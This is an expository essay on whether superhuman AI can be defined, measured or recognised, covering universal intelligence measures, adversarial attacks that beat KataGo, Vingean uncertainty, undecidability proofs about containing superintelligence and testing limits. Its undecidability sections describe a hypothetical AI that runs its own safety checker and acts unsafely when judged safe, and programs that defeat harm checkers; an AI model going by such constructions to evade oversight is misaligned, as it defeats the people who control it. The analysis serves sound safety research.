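Programs have different lengths on different computers, so the weights depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect of changing the reference machine can be arbitrarily large. They take AIXI, built for one reference machine, and describe an environment in which its first action brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. On a suitable second machine, this environment has such a short program that it carries 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. The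 second machine doesn't have to be very exotic. Making the programs for all the other environments ten bits longer is enough, because that divides their weights by about a thousand.

A similar construction can rank any computable agent near the top, including one that does nothing. In that case, the environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, and gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. On a machine where this environment has enough weight, doing nothing ranks as almost the most intelligent policy.

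Leike and Hutter concede that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily machines can simulate each other, but his calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that can run a standard machine's programs with a short translator, though the choice of standard machine is then arbitrary instead.

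Much of the measure is still useful. Anyone who chooses a reference machine gets a definite ranking that others can check. The idea of judging agents by their results in many environments doesn't depend on the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends that idea but rejects using Occam's razor to weight the environments. But the measure can't provide a ranking that people must accept regardless of which weights they prefer.

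The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They argue that any formula for combining many abilities into one number has an about equally plausible alternative that gives a very different result. They describe AI as a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than most people at others. The more uneven an AI's abilities are, the more the choice of formula matters. If an AI were far better than people at nearly everything, most reasonable formulas would give it a higher score.

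### Better at everything

Dominance avoids the problem of weights, but no agent dominates another across all possible environments. Leike and Hutter also proved that an agent that does better than another in one computable environment must do worse in some other. Wherever two agents choose differently, some possible environment rewards one choice and punishes the other, and even a Power would do worse than a stone in an environment that punished all movement.

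This is why Bostrom's definition of superintelligence refers to "domains of interest". In practice, these domains come from what people want done or are afraid of. A list that includes science, strategy, persuasion and programming but leaves out environments that penalize movement is the right one for asking whether an AI could outwit its overseers, even though it is not mathematically objective.

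In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people pay too much attention to their own domains. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything any other agent can learn, and by that standard humans aren't general. Programs can recover a password from the sound of typing and tell from a retinal image whether someone smokes, but no unaided person can do either. He also quotes AI researcher Yann LeCun's example of an infant whose million optic nerve fibres have been randomly rearranged. The fibres would still carry the same information, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

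These examples show that human abilities are specialised, but not that a fully general agent could exist. People who have the right program can also recover the password. Yampolskiy also concludes that general AI and superintelligence are the same thing, but this follows only because he sets the standard for general AI so high. He suggests that an agent combining the programs of 2020 would have outperformed any individual person on average over all possible problems. That agent would still have been useless at most jobs, so this average is a poor guide to whether AI has overtaken people.

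*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a way to test for dominance. To reach its top level, superintelligence, a system must beat groups of human experts in every family of tasks on a fixed list, under the same conditions. It must also meet targets for cost, coordination and how fast it improves itself. For each family, testers average the differences between the system's and the experts' scores, then divide that average by its standard error, which measures how far it might be off by chance. The suggested threshold for this ratio is 2.

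The result measures how sure testers can be that the system leads the experts, but reveals little about the size of the lead. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the differences between system and experts have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.02 and the system needs an average lead of 0.04 to pass. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.001 and a lead of 0.002 is enough. A system could pass this part of the test in every family and be only slightly better than the experts, who could probably follow most of its work. To identify a Power, a scale would also need a minimum lead.

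### Winning against people

In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, the economist Ismail (2022) calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, is never outperformed in any game, and never plays below the human average in the judgement of experts. One player outperforms another by earning more on average when the two play repeatedly and swap roles. Ismail proves that no such AI can exist if people can read its program and so know its strategy, they always choose the best reply to that strategy, and the AI can't copy or predict their minds.

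The proof uses the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each can either stop the game and take the larger share of a pot of money, or continue and let the pot grow. If both players reason backwards from the end, the last player to move will stop, so the player before will stop first, and so on back to the opening move. In experiments, people rarely stop at once. They continue for several rounds and earn much more. An AI that stopped at once would therefore fail the definition, because it would play worse than the average person. An AI that is fairly likely to continue also fails, because a human who has read its program can work out the best moment to stop and earn more than the AI does.

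The proof needs all three conditions, and they largely determine its result. A human who can read an opponent's whole strategy and calculate the perfect reply has an enormous advantage, and calculating that reply to a complicated opponent would itself take superhuman ability. Earning less than the other player in the centipede game is also weak evidence of lower intelligence, since an agent that wants money may do better by letting the pot grow and accepting the smaller share.

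Something close to Ismail's first condition has held in Go. Go programs overtook the best human players in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Wang, Gleave and colleagues later trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, a newer program stronger than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The attacker could look up KataGo's evaluation of any position. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though even amateurs could beat the attacker. Its main trick was to draw KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it was too late to save them. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without a computer's help during play.

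Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats champions, and champions beat amateurs. A single Elo rating for each player can't represent this cycle.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried to defend the program by training it on positions of this kind, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against them. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

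KataGo was still far better than any human at ordinary Go. Its losses show that an agent can be superhuman against opponents who play normally and yet lose to someone who has had time to study a fixed copy of it. The researchers found this flaw by training another AI, so the losses don't show that a weak player can expect to find one unaided. A system that continued to learn, or that prevented its opponents from practising on a copy, would be harder to beat this way.

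### Imitating the other mind

In *What is Intelligence?*, Mitropolsky (2026) proposes ranking minds by imitation, generalising the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Agent B talks to a partner who is either another copy of B or agent A pretending to be B. If B can barely do better than chance at telling which, A ranks at least as high as B. If B also can't pass for A when A is the judge, A ranks strictly higher. The reasoning is that A can then do everything B can, as far as B can tell, but B can't do everything A can.

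This test is useful for comparisons with a superhuman AI because the people who run it know who the partner was, so they can score the AI's guesses even if they don't know how it makes them.

The method probably does not give a full ranking. Mitropolsky states without proof that any two agents are comparable, but two agents could each have a skill that the other lacks, in which case each would expose the other. A ranking should also be transitive, so that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Mitropolsky proves transitivity only for a special class of agents and a modified test in which the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself. Imitation is also a separate skill from intelligence, and a brilliant mathematician might be unable to pass for a teenager. A judge who asks only easy questions will be fooled by almost anyone. When he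 published the idea in March 2026, Mitropolsky was planning experiments with current AI models.

### An IQ for AI

A 2026 proposal rates an AI by how few people can match it, which avoids having to define intelligence. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so each score corresponds to how rare it is to score that high. About one person in 40 scores above 130, for example. If only one person in a million can match an AI at something, the AI gets the IQ that only one person in a million reaches.

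On average, about one American every two years gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, so this is roughly one person in eight million. That rarity corresponds to an IQ of about 177. Several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

The count understates how many people have the ability, because many who could have done well never trained for the Olympiad. But even if ten times as many people could have got a perfect score, the corresponding IQ would fall only to about 171. A more serious problem is that the scale stops at an IQ of about 195, which corresponds to one person among the world's eight billion. Beyond that there is nobody to count, so the method can't measure how far above people an AI is. It also rates two systems with perfect scores as equal, even if one of them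 could have solved much harder problems.

Gabriel Alfour, who writes about the risks of AI, had already objected to the idea of an IQ for AI. IQ is useful for people because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. A person's arithmetic score, for example, helps predict their vocabulary score. Alfour argued that nobody had found such a pattern in AI, where abilities kept appearing in an order no one expected. Models could write essays and pass professional exams before they could reliably count the letters in a word.

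His argument is too strong as a claim about how AI models compare with each other. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single common factor accounts for most of the variation in language models' scores on standard tests. His argument is much more convincing as an objection to comparing models with people. A person with an IQ of 177 would almost certainly be good at many things besides mathematics, but an AI with the same Olympiad score might not be. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how models that could solve a school word problem did much worse when someone added an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the kiwis were rather small. Those results are from 2025, and newer models may not make the same mistake.

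Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that neither a high IQ score nor a silly mistake shows whether an AI is broadly capable. People fall for optical illusions, and these errors would look ridiculous to a mind that didn't make them, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

### AI and human experts in late 2026

By late 2026 the results of direct comparisons with experts depended heavily on the task, but AI was ahead in at least one part of scientific research. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models and 24 human researchers choose experiments in AI research. Both groups worked on eight problems under the same budgets, and a separate coding program ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the result. With a budget of 40 hours on a specialised AI chip, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the human researchers at roughly a thirtieth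 of the cost. But the problems all had easily checked results, and the models mostly made incremental improvements and had few new ideas. Nobody tested whether the models could choose a worthwhile problem.

Models did worse at judging research proposals. *TASTE*, a different benchmark despite its name, tests whether they can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human experts chose correctly about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 48% at low effort and 60% at its highest effort. The experts could discuss and revise their judgements while the models worked alone, though the researchers argued that a model can use extra thinking time for the same purpose. But the experts agreed with outside researchers more often than chance only after discussion, and only on the pairs they felt strongly about. If the correct answers come from expert opinion, a model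 with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

These results come from two different models and don't show an AI that dominated human experts. Whether AI was ahead on average depends on how much weight each ability gets. Someone could reasonably put it ahead by giving the most weight to mathematics and well-defined research problems, or behind by giving the most weight to judging which research is worth doing.

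The answer also depends on which humans are in the comparison. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The projects come from fields as different as architecture, video animation and data analysis, so the AI's work is compared with a different specialist's each time. Few freelancers could match the specialists in more than one or two of these fields. An AI that matched them on a third of the projects might therefore outscore any individual human on the index, even though its work was worse than the specialist's on most projects.

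## Two arguments that superior intelligence cannot be recognised

A definition of "more intelligent" is of little use if nobody can tell which systems meet it. Two arguments lead to the conclusion that people could not identify such systems with any test. One starts from the observation that nobody can predict what a much smarter mind will do. The other uses theorems about what one computer program can determine about another. Each argument starts from a true claim that is much weaker than its conclusion.

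### The story Vinge could not write

Vinge ran into the problem of prediction early in his career, when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He tried a similar story, but the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, quotes Vinge's account.

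An author has to think of an idea before giving it to a character, so an author who can do that is as clever as the character. Writers can get around this by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, or by deciding who the murderer is before the detective works it out. But the author still understands every step, and nobody facing a real superintelligence can choose the solution in advance.

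Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the point into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof shows only that people cannot predict every decision accurately. A person might still get 99 in 100 right, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance.

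Someone who can predict a program's decisions can make the same decisions only if the predictions arrive in time. A person with the program's code could in principle work through it by hand and reach its decision centuries too late. An overseer could also predict the program perfectly, without becoming any smarter, by running a second copy first, as long as both copies receive the same inputs and neither uses randomness. The overseer and the copy together are as smart as the original, but if they count as a single predictor, the proof limits only what unaided people can predict.

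The step from making the same decisions to being equally smart is the weakest. If a superintelligence refused every request, anyone could predict its answers, and a child who also refused every request would make the same decisions without being as smart. For the step to hold, the predictions would have to cover what the system would do in every situation it might face, including those in which it has a reason to use its abilities. Some of these situations, such as a game of tic-tac-toe, would still be too easy to matter. Arbital makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play.

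With these repairs, the proof supports only the conclusion that no unaided person can foresee, in time and without error, everything a smarter agent would do in difficult situations. It does not follow that people couldn't recognise such an agent. The proof even suggests a test, since people who could reliably predict a system's decisions on hard problems would have good evidence that it was no smarter than they were at those problems.

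### Predicting the result but not the moves

Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its moves when they built a program that played better than they did, but they still knew that it would try to win. An amateur playing against it can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict its next move.

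Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take but confident of the outcome it will reach.

An amateur chess player can expect to lose to Deep Blue without being able to predict its exact moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose that at each turn the amateur writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks its move at random with those probabilities. The amateur's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet the amateur expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

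The amateur should also react differently to surprises. When Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, it has probably found something that the amateur missed, so the amateur's position is worse than it looked. When RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked a bad move by chance. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that nobody can see all the consequences of the rules of chess. Knowing that an opponent sees more of them is therefore extra information, which move-by-move forecasts leave out.

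Someone who can't follow a game can still test the belief that one player is smarter than the other. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and would guess the same next move for either. But he predicts that Kasparov will win, and a loss would count against his belief.

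He also describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To predict the arrival, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

In chess, people estimate a player's strength, and so know whether the player is good enough, from earlier games. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. Deep Blue lost its first match against him in 1996, and before the 1997 rematch nobody could be sure of the result, even though everyone knew Deep Blue was trying to win. Vingean uncertainty describes how people should think about an agent once they have good reason to believe it is smarter than they are, but it does not supply that reason.

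### When nobody knows the agent's goal

Kasparov and Deep Blue had obvious goals. In an essay on predicting AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that people don't know the goals of modern AI systems. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but developers now train their systems, and training can produce a goal that nobody intended. Their example is a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to seek out the colour red, in which case it might paint the floor red once it has some paint. To find out which goal it learned, someone has to predict what it will do, so the appeal to goals assumes the predictions it was meant to provide.

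This is a good objection to confident predictions of what a superintelligence would do if left to itself. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people can recognise superior ability, because a tester can set an unsolved problem and know what would count as a solution. A solution is evidence of ability whatever the system's goals are. A failure is harder to interpret, since the system may not have been trying.

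Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no reliable method could predict whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely. They assume that such a method would have to be simpler than the system itself, though they admit they have no proof of this. If so, the system could run the method on itself and learn the result of its deliberation before deliberating. They think this is impossible, because a reasoner has to weigh the reasons to find out which conclusion they support.

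But someone who predicted that the result would be safe would know only one feature of it. A chess program's designers know that its next move will be legal, but the program still has to search for a good one. Similarly, a person can be certain that tonight's dinner won't be poisonous before deciding what to cook.

Yampolskiy collects several predictions from other writers that don't depend on an agent's goals. Arbital's contributors, for example, doubt that even an arbitrarily smart agent could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people know the rules of chemistry so precisely. Bostrom argued that if several superintelligences competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour.

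### Strategies people would not recognise

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a strong form, in which the agent relies on facts that the observer doesn't know, so the observer would not recognise a winning strategy even after seeing it. For example, people in the eleventh century could have understood a plan to cool a house with river water, but a drawing of an air conditioner would have given them no reason to think that it would work, because they didn't know the necessary physics.

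A Power would be uncontainable in this strong sense, so overseers couldn't judge its plans by reading them. But once the air conditioner in the example was running, anyone could have felt the cold air and concluded that its maker knew something they did not. People can recognise superior ability this way whenever it produces results they can observe. It is much harder when the results take decades to appear, or when someone could have faked them.

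An agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter. Arbital points out that an AI might search among options that people find hard to think about, and so surprise them while being less competent overall. This happened in Go, where an attacking program trapped KataGo even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

A simpler example is a chess program that chooses its moves at random. When it has 30 legal moves, a world champion can guess its choice only one time in 30, but will beat it easily. The same champion could guess many of a top chess program's moves, because in many positions only one move is any good. The weaker program is therefore harder to predict, which is a problem for Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Surprising actions are evidence of superior intelligence only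 if they keep succeeding.

### A machine of unknown purpose

Success is harder to judge without knowing what an agent was trying to do. In *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines finding a machine on an alien planet. Its cables carry large currents and are made of a flexible material that superconducts at high temperatures, and its dozens of gears mesh perfectly. He has no idea what the machine is for, but he concludes that something intelligent made it.

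He explains that the parts solve problems that arise under many different goals. Hard metal keeps its shape, which helps any machine that has to keep working the same way. Gears carry force from one place to another, whatever its purpose, while most randomly shaped parts would jam or fly apart. The inference depends on the makers having fairly stable goals. If their goals constantly changed at random, no arrangement of matter would serve them better than any other, so an observer couldn't distinguish their machines from dust.

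Several readers objected that this was close to the watchmaker argument, which inferred a divine designer from the intricacy of living things. Darwin showed that natural selection could produce that intricacy without a designer. One reader added that evolution has also produced gears and electrical conductors. Well-made parts are therefore evidence of some process that selects what works, but an observer needs further evidence to show that the process was intelligent.

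People also disagree about how familiar an alien intelligence would look. The physicist Stephen Wolfram holds, on his website Wolfram Science, that people recognise intelligence only in systems whose details are similar enough to their own. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued the opposite in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He expected intelligent aliens to break hard problems into subgoals, plan before filling in details and ration scarce resources, because these methods seem essential for solving hard problems quickly.

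Wolfram's view gives a reason to expect that people will sometimes fail to recognise the work of an intelligence. They would see the makers' skill in a machine with gears and cables, but might mistake a machine that worked on principles unknown to them for a rock. Inspection can therefore provide good evidence that an intelligence made something, but much weaker evidence that none did.

Even a clear case of design would not show how intelligent the designers were. If the cables were beyond anything human engineers could make, the aliens would have to know more than people do. But they might have acquired that knowledge over ten thousand years of research, with each of them no smarter than a human engineer. To infer superior intelligence from a superior product, an observer has to know something about how long the work took and how much help the maker had.

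The unpredictability argument therefore holds for foresight, because people can't list everything a smarter agent might do and so can't prepare for all of it, but they can still look at what the agent has done.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The second argument concerns programs that examine other programs. Some programs finish and others run forever, and it is often easy to tell which. But it can be hard even for a simple program, such as one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Knowing whether this program stops would tell us whether Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is true. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines whether any given program will finish on any given input.

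Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is "halts" and halting if H's answer is "runs forever". When D receives its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

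*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same trick to AI. It describes a system that contains a copy of the program meant to check its safety. The system runs this checker on itself and acts unsafely if the result is "safe".

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result to almost every question about a program's input-output behaviour, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have a given property of this behaviour and others don't, no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

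Working as a calculator is one such property. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, works as a calculator. If T runs forever, the new program never produces anything. A method that could recognise every calculator could therefore be used to determine whether T halts, and Turing proved that no method can determine this for every T.

The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Anyone can count the lines in a program, whatever it does when it runs.

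### From halting to harm, and from harm to intelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use these results in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that no method can guarantee that a superintelligence is harmless. They treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. To contain it, people would need a checker that determines whether running R on D would harm anyone, and a controller that runs R only if it would harm no one.

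To show that a perfect checker is impossible, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It receives another program T and an input I, and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can't affect anyone.
2. If T finishes, it does something that harms people.

HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I. A checker that worked for every program would work for HaltHarm, and its answer would show whether T halts on I. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker can exist.

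The proof is sound, but it concerns arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program and could harm people. Even if both assumptions are true of a real system, that system might never run HaltHarm, just as a laptop that could run any virus might never be infected.

A controller can also avoid the theorem by running only programs that it can prove harmless. It will wrongly reject many harmless programs but never run a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that approximate methods exist, and conclude that people would have to accept some error, however small.

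In a short section, "Deciding Intelligence", they apply Rice's theorem to superintelligence itself. Some programs display superintelligence and others don't, so they infer that no method can decide which ones do. They conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". If they are right, nobody could certify that a system is a Power.

But they state Rice's theorem too broadly, as if it covered every property that some programs have and others lack. It covers only properties of a program's input-output behaviour. Whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, for example, is easy to check. Their argument therefore works only if superintelligence depends solely on input-output behaviour.

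### Whether intelligence depends on speed

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that a program's intelligence depends on its speed as well as its answers. If ChatGPT had given the same answers but needed a year for each one, people would have thought it less intelligent. The link to speed is even clearer for superintelligence, because a system that surpasses people at every intellectual activity has to beat them at bullet chess, in which players have hardly any time to think.

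Fox then proves that no property with a time limit can depend on input-output behaviour alone. A programmer can add pointless loops to any program that meets the limit, so that it gives the same answers but too slowly. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to such a property. Fox presents the link between intelligence and speed as a conjecture, and leaves open whether some other theorem might make intelligence undecidable.

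The difficulty remains even with a time limit. Suppose a fast superintelligent program exists. For any program T, we can write a new program that receives a question of n letters and first runs T for n steps. If T has halted by then, the new program answers with nonsense. Otherwise it passes the question to the superintelligent program. The new program is always fast. If T never halts, it answers every question brilliantly, and if T halts, it answers every sufficiently long question with nonsense. A method that could recognise every program that is fast and brilliant on questions of all lengths would therefore solve the halting problem.

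The construction needs questions of unlimited length. If T halts after a trillion steps, the program fails only on questions of at least a trillion letters, which nobody will ever ask. Suppose instead that superintelligence means answering well, within a time limit, any question a person could actually ask. There are finitely many such questions, so a tester could in principle ask each one and wait out the time limit. Undecidability is therefore a problem for definitions of superintelligence that cover infinitely many situations, which a practical definition doesn't have to do.

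### All programs and one program

Where undecidability does apply, it rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to find the answer for a particular program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that no method can recognise every program that works as a calculator, yet engineers still build reliable calculators. They need to understand only the calculator they are building, and nobody has designed it to defeat their tests.

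Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI is a harder case because a highly intelligent system could probably simulate any program. They put the burden of proof on whoever calls such a system safe. This is reasonable, but it makes the evidence harder, not impossible, to get.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the difference between one case and all cases. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes symbols on a blank tape. Among machines with the same number of internal states, it is the one that writes the most symbols before it halts. No method can identify the busy beavers of every size. At the time of their paper, even the five-state case was open, because nobody had proved that about 40 oddly behaved machines would run forever.

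In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases, proving that a machine discovered in 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state champion. It used a range of methods, each of which worked on only some machines. The result is consistent with the theorem, because the methods have to become more complicated without limit as the number of states grows.

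### Finite machines

Turing's and Rice's theorems are about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, and that if its input is L bits long, a tester could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs.

In practice, nobody could do this, because a question of 40 letters, at eight bits a letter, takes up 320 bits. Those bits can be arranged in 2^320 ways, or about 10^96, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The calculation is also no longer guaranteed to finish when the network is run in a loop, as it is in AI agents, unless the designers limit the number of steps.

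Melo and colleagues prefer to build AI systems from parts with proven properties rather than check arbitrary systems afterwards. This could help with safety if someone could write a program that judges whether each output is acceptable. It is less useful for recognising superintelligence, because the program would have to distinguish a superintelligent answer from a merely good one.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that running an AI on finite hardware does not make its alignment verifiable. He accepts that an exhaustive search could in principle check one fixed finite system, but he thinks a useful guarantee would have to cover every finite system that the AI might run on or turn itself into.

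For this he relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no method can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true of all finite structures. The reason is again the halting problem. For any program, a logician can write a statement that describes a complete record of the program running until it halts. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if the program halts.

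The theorem depends on there being no upper limit on a system's size, but nobody has to certify hardware of every size. With a limit, such as all the computers on Earth, there are only finitely many systems to consider, so exhaustive search is again possible in principle.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even one finite system can be too difficult in practice. He shows that the check is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This result depends on his unproven assumption that the safety requirements for a self-improving AI need a particularly expressive logical language. He grants that many requirements in that language may be easy to check.

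He adds that some checks would take exponential time if P and PSPACE are different, but this does not follow. The difference would rule out methods whose running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. There might still be methods whose running time grows like n^(log n), which eventually grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

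He proves that no method can decide in every case whether a safety property of an AI that rewrites its own program will survive the next rewrite. As he explains, this is Rice's theorem applied to a different property, so it too is a result about programs in general, not about any particular one. An overseer could pause the AI after each rewrite and examine the new version, though this might be slow and might miss something.

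Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing matters most for recognising intelligence. A tester can see a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. He describes a system that behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all others, so it passes every test. A system of low intelligence could pass for a highly intelligent one in the same way.

But whoever builds such a system has to know the test questions in advance, and one new question would expose it. Random questions can also reveal rarer failures. If a system fails on one question in a hundred, the chance that it answers 500 random questions correctly is less than 1%. Passing such a test is not proof, and it is evidence only about the kind of questions in the sample.

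These results are about safety, but most of the reasoning would apply equally to superintelligence, and so would the objections. Gumbau Mezquita himself treats it as an empirical question whether a particular system ever fails in cases nobody has checked.

The undecidability argument thus rules out an infallible procedure for deciding whether any possible program is superintelligent. Nobody has an infallible procedure for recognising good surgeons either, but hospitals learn a great deal from a surgeon's record. An overseer can likewise study a particular AI's record to judge whether it exceeds human intelligence, but has to accept some risk of being wrong.

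## Measuring ability above the level of the best humans

An AI's record is evidence of its ability only if someone can score it. Scores can help to answer three separate questions: whether a system is more capable than humans, how much more capable it is, and which of two such systems is more capable. A method that answers one of these questions well may hardly help with the others. For example, a test might show that two systems both exceed humans without showing by how much or which one is ahead.

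### When the people who mark the test fall behind

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, illustrates the problem with chess. Suppose someone in 1970 wanted to track the progress of chess programs. Mac Hack VI was competitive in some human tournaments but had no chance against grandmasters, so matches against grandmasters would have revealed little. Asking grandmasters to grade the programs' moves would have been a better test. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades, because the programs with the best grades would also have been the strongest players.

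By the late 1990s the test would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters prefer aren't always the ones that win. When a program of their own strength chose a different move, either could have been right. Ten years later the leading programs were all better than the best humans, and a program could have lost marks for choosing a better move than the one its graders preferred.

Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions, its human answer key is wrong on 10% of them, and a model is right on 99%, with errors that are independent of the key's. The model agrees with the key when both are right (0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891) and when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001), so it scores about 89%. A model that always gives the key's answer scores 100%, although it is right on only 90% of the questions.

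A human expert can also outscore the better model. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of the questions and shares half of the key's errors, perhaps from having read the same textbooks. The expert and the key are both right on 85% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 5%, so the expert scores 90%. Anyone relying on the scores would conclude that the model is slightly worse than the expert, though it makes a tenth as many mistakes.

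A flawed answer key can still show which of two systems is better, even when both are better than the people who wrote it. If the models' errors are independent of the key's, the more accurate model gets the higher score on average. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 82%, while one that is right 99% of the time would score 89%. The ranking becomes unreliable when one of the systems has learned the key-writers' mistakes, which can easily happen when developers train models on human writing and human labels.

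People can also correct an answer key by rechecking the questions where a strong model disagrees with it. In the example, the model disagrees with the key on 10.8% of the questions and is right on 11 out of 12 of those. But this works only if people can recognise the right answer when they see it, or can wait for events to reveal it.

Manheim's medical examples show how much that can require. An AI might find a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one, and this would count as a false alarm under the answer key. If the patient is diagnosed a year later, the hospital could discover that the AI was right, but only if someone went back to check, which Manheim thinks is unlikely. Treatments are even harder to judge because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them, so the patient would never take it and nobody would learn whether it worked. A clinical trial could test the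 treatment, but doctors would first have to agree to give some patients a treatment they believed was a mistake.

Manheim concludes that when AI systems become superhuman in most domains, people won't know it. His own example of self-driving cars shows that this is too broad. He accepts that these cars are already safer than human drivers, because anyone can count accidents without judging each driving decision. But the size of their lead is unknown, because the cars keep to the speed limit and nobody learns whether they would still be safer than human drivers at much higher speeds. His examples better support the claim that people can't tell how far a system exceeds them.

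### Running out of questions

Even with a perfect answer key, a test can no longer tell systems apart once they get nearly everything right, which is called saturation. A system that answers 100 questions correctly probably makes errors on fewer than 3% of such questions, since at a higher error rate it would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. But a system that errs once in a thousand questions and one that errs once in a million would both usually get 100 out of 100.

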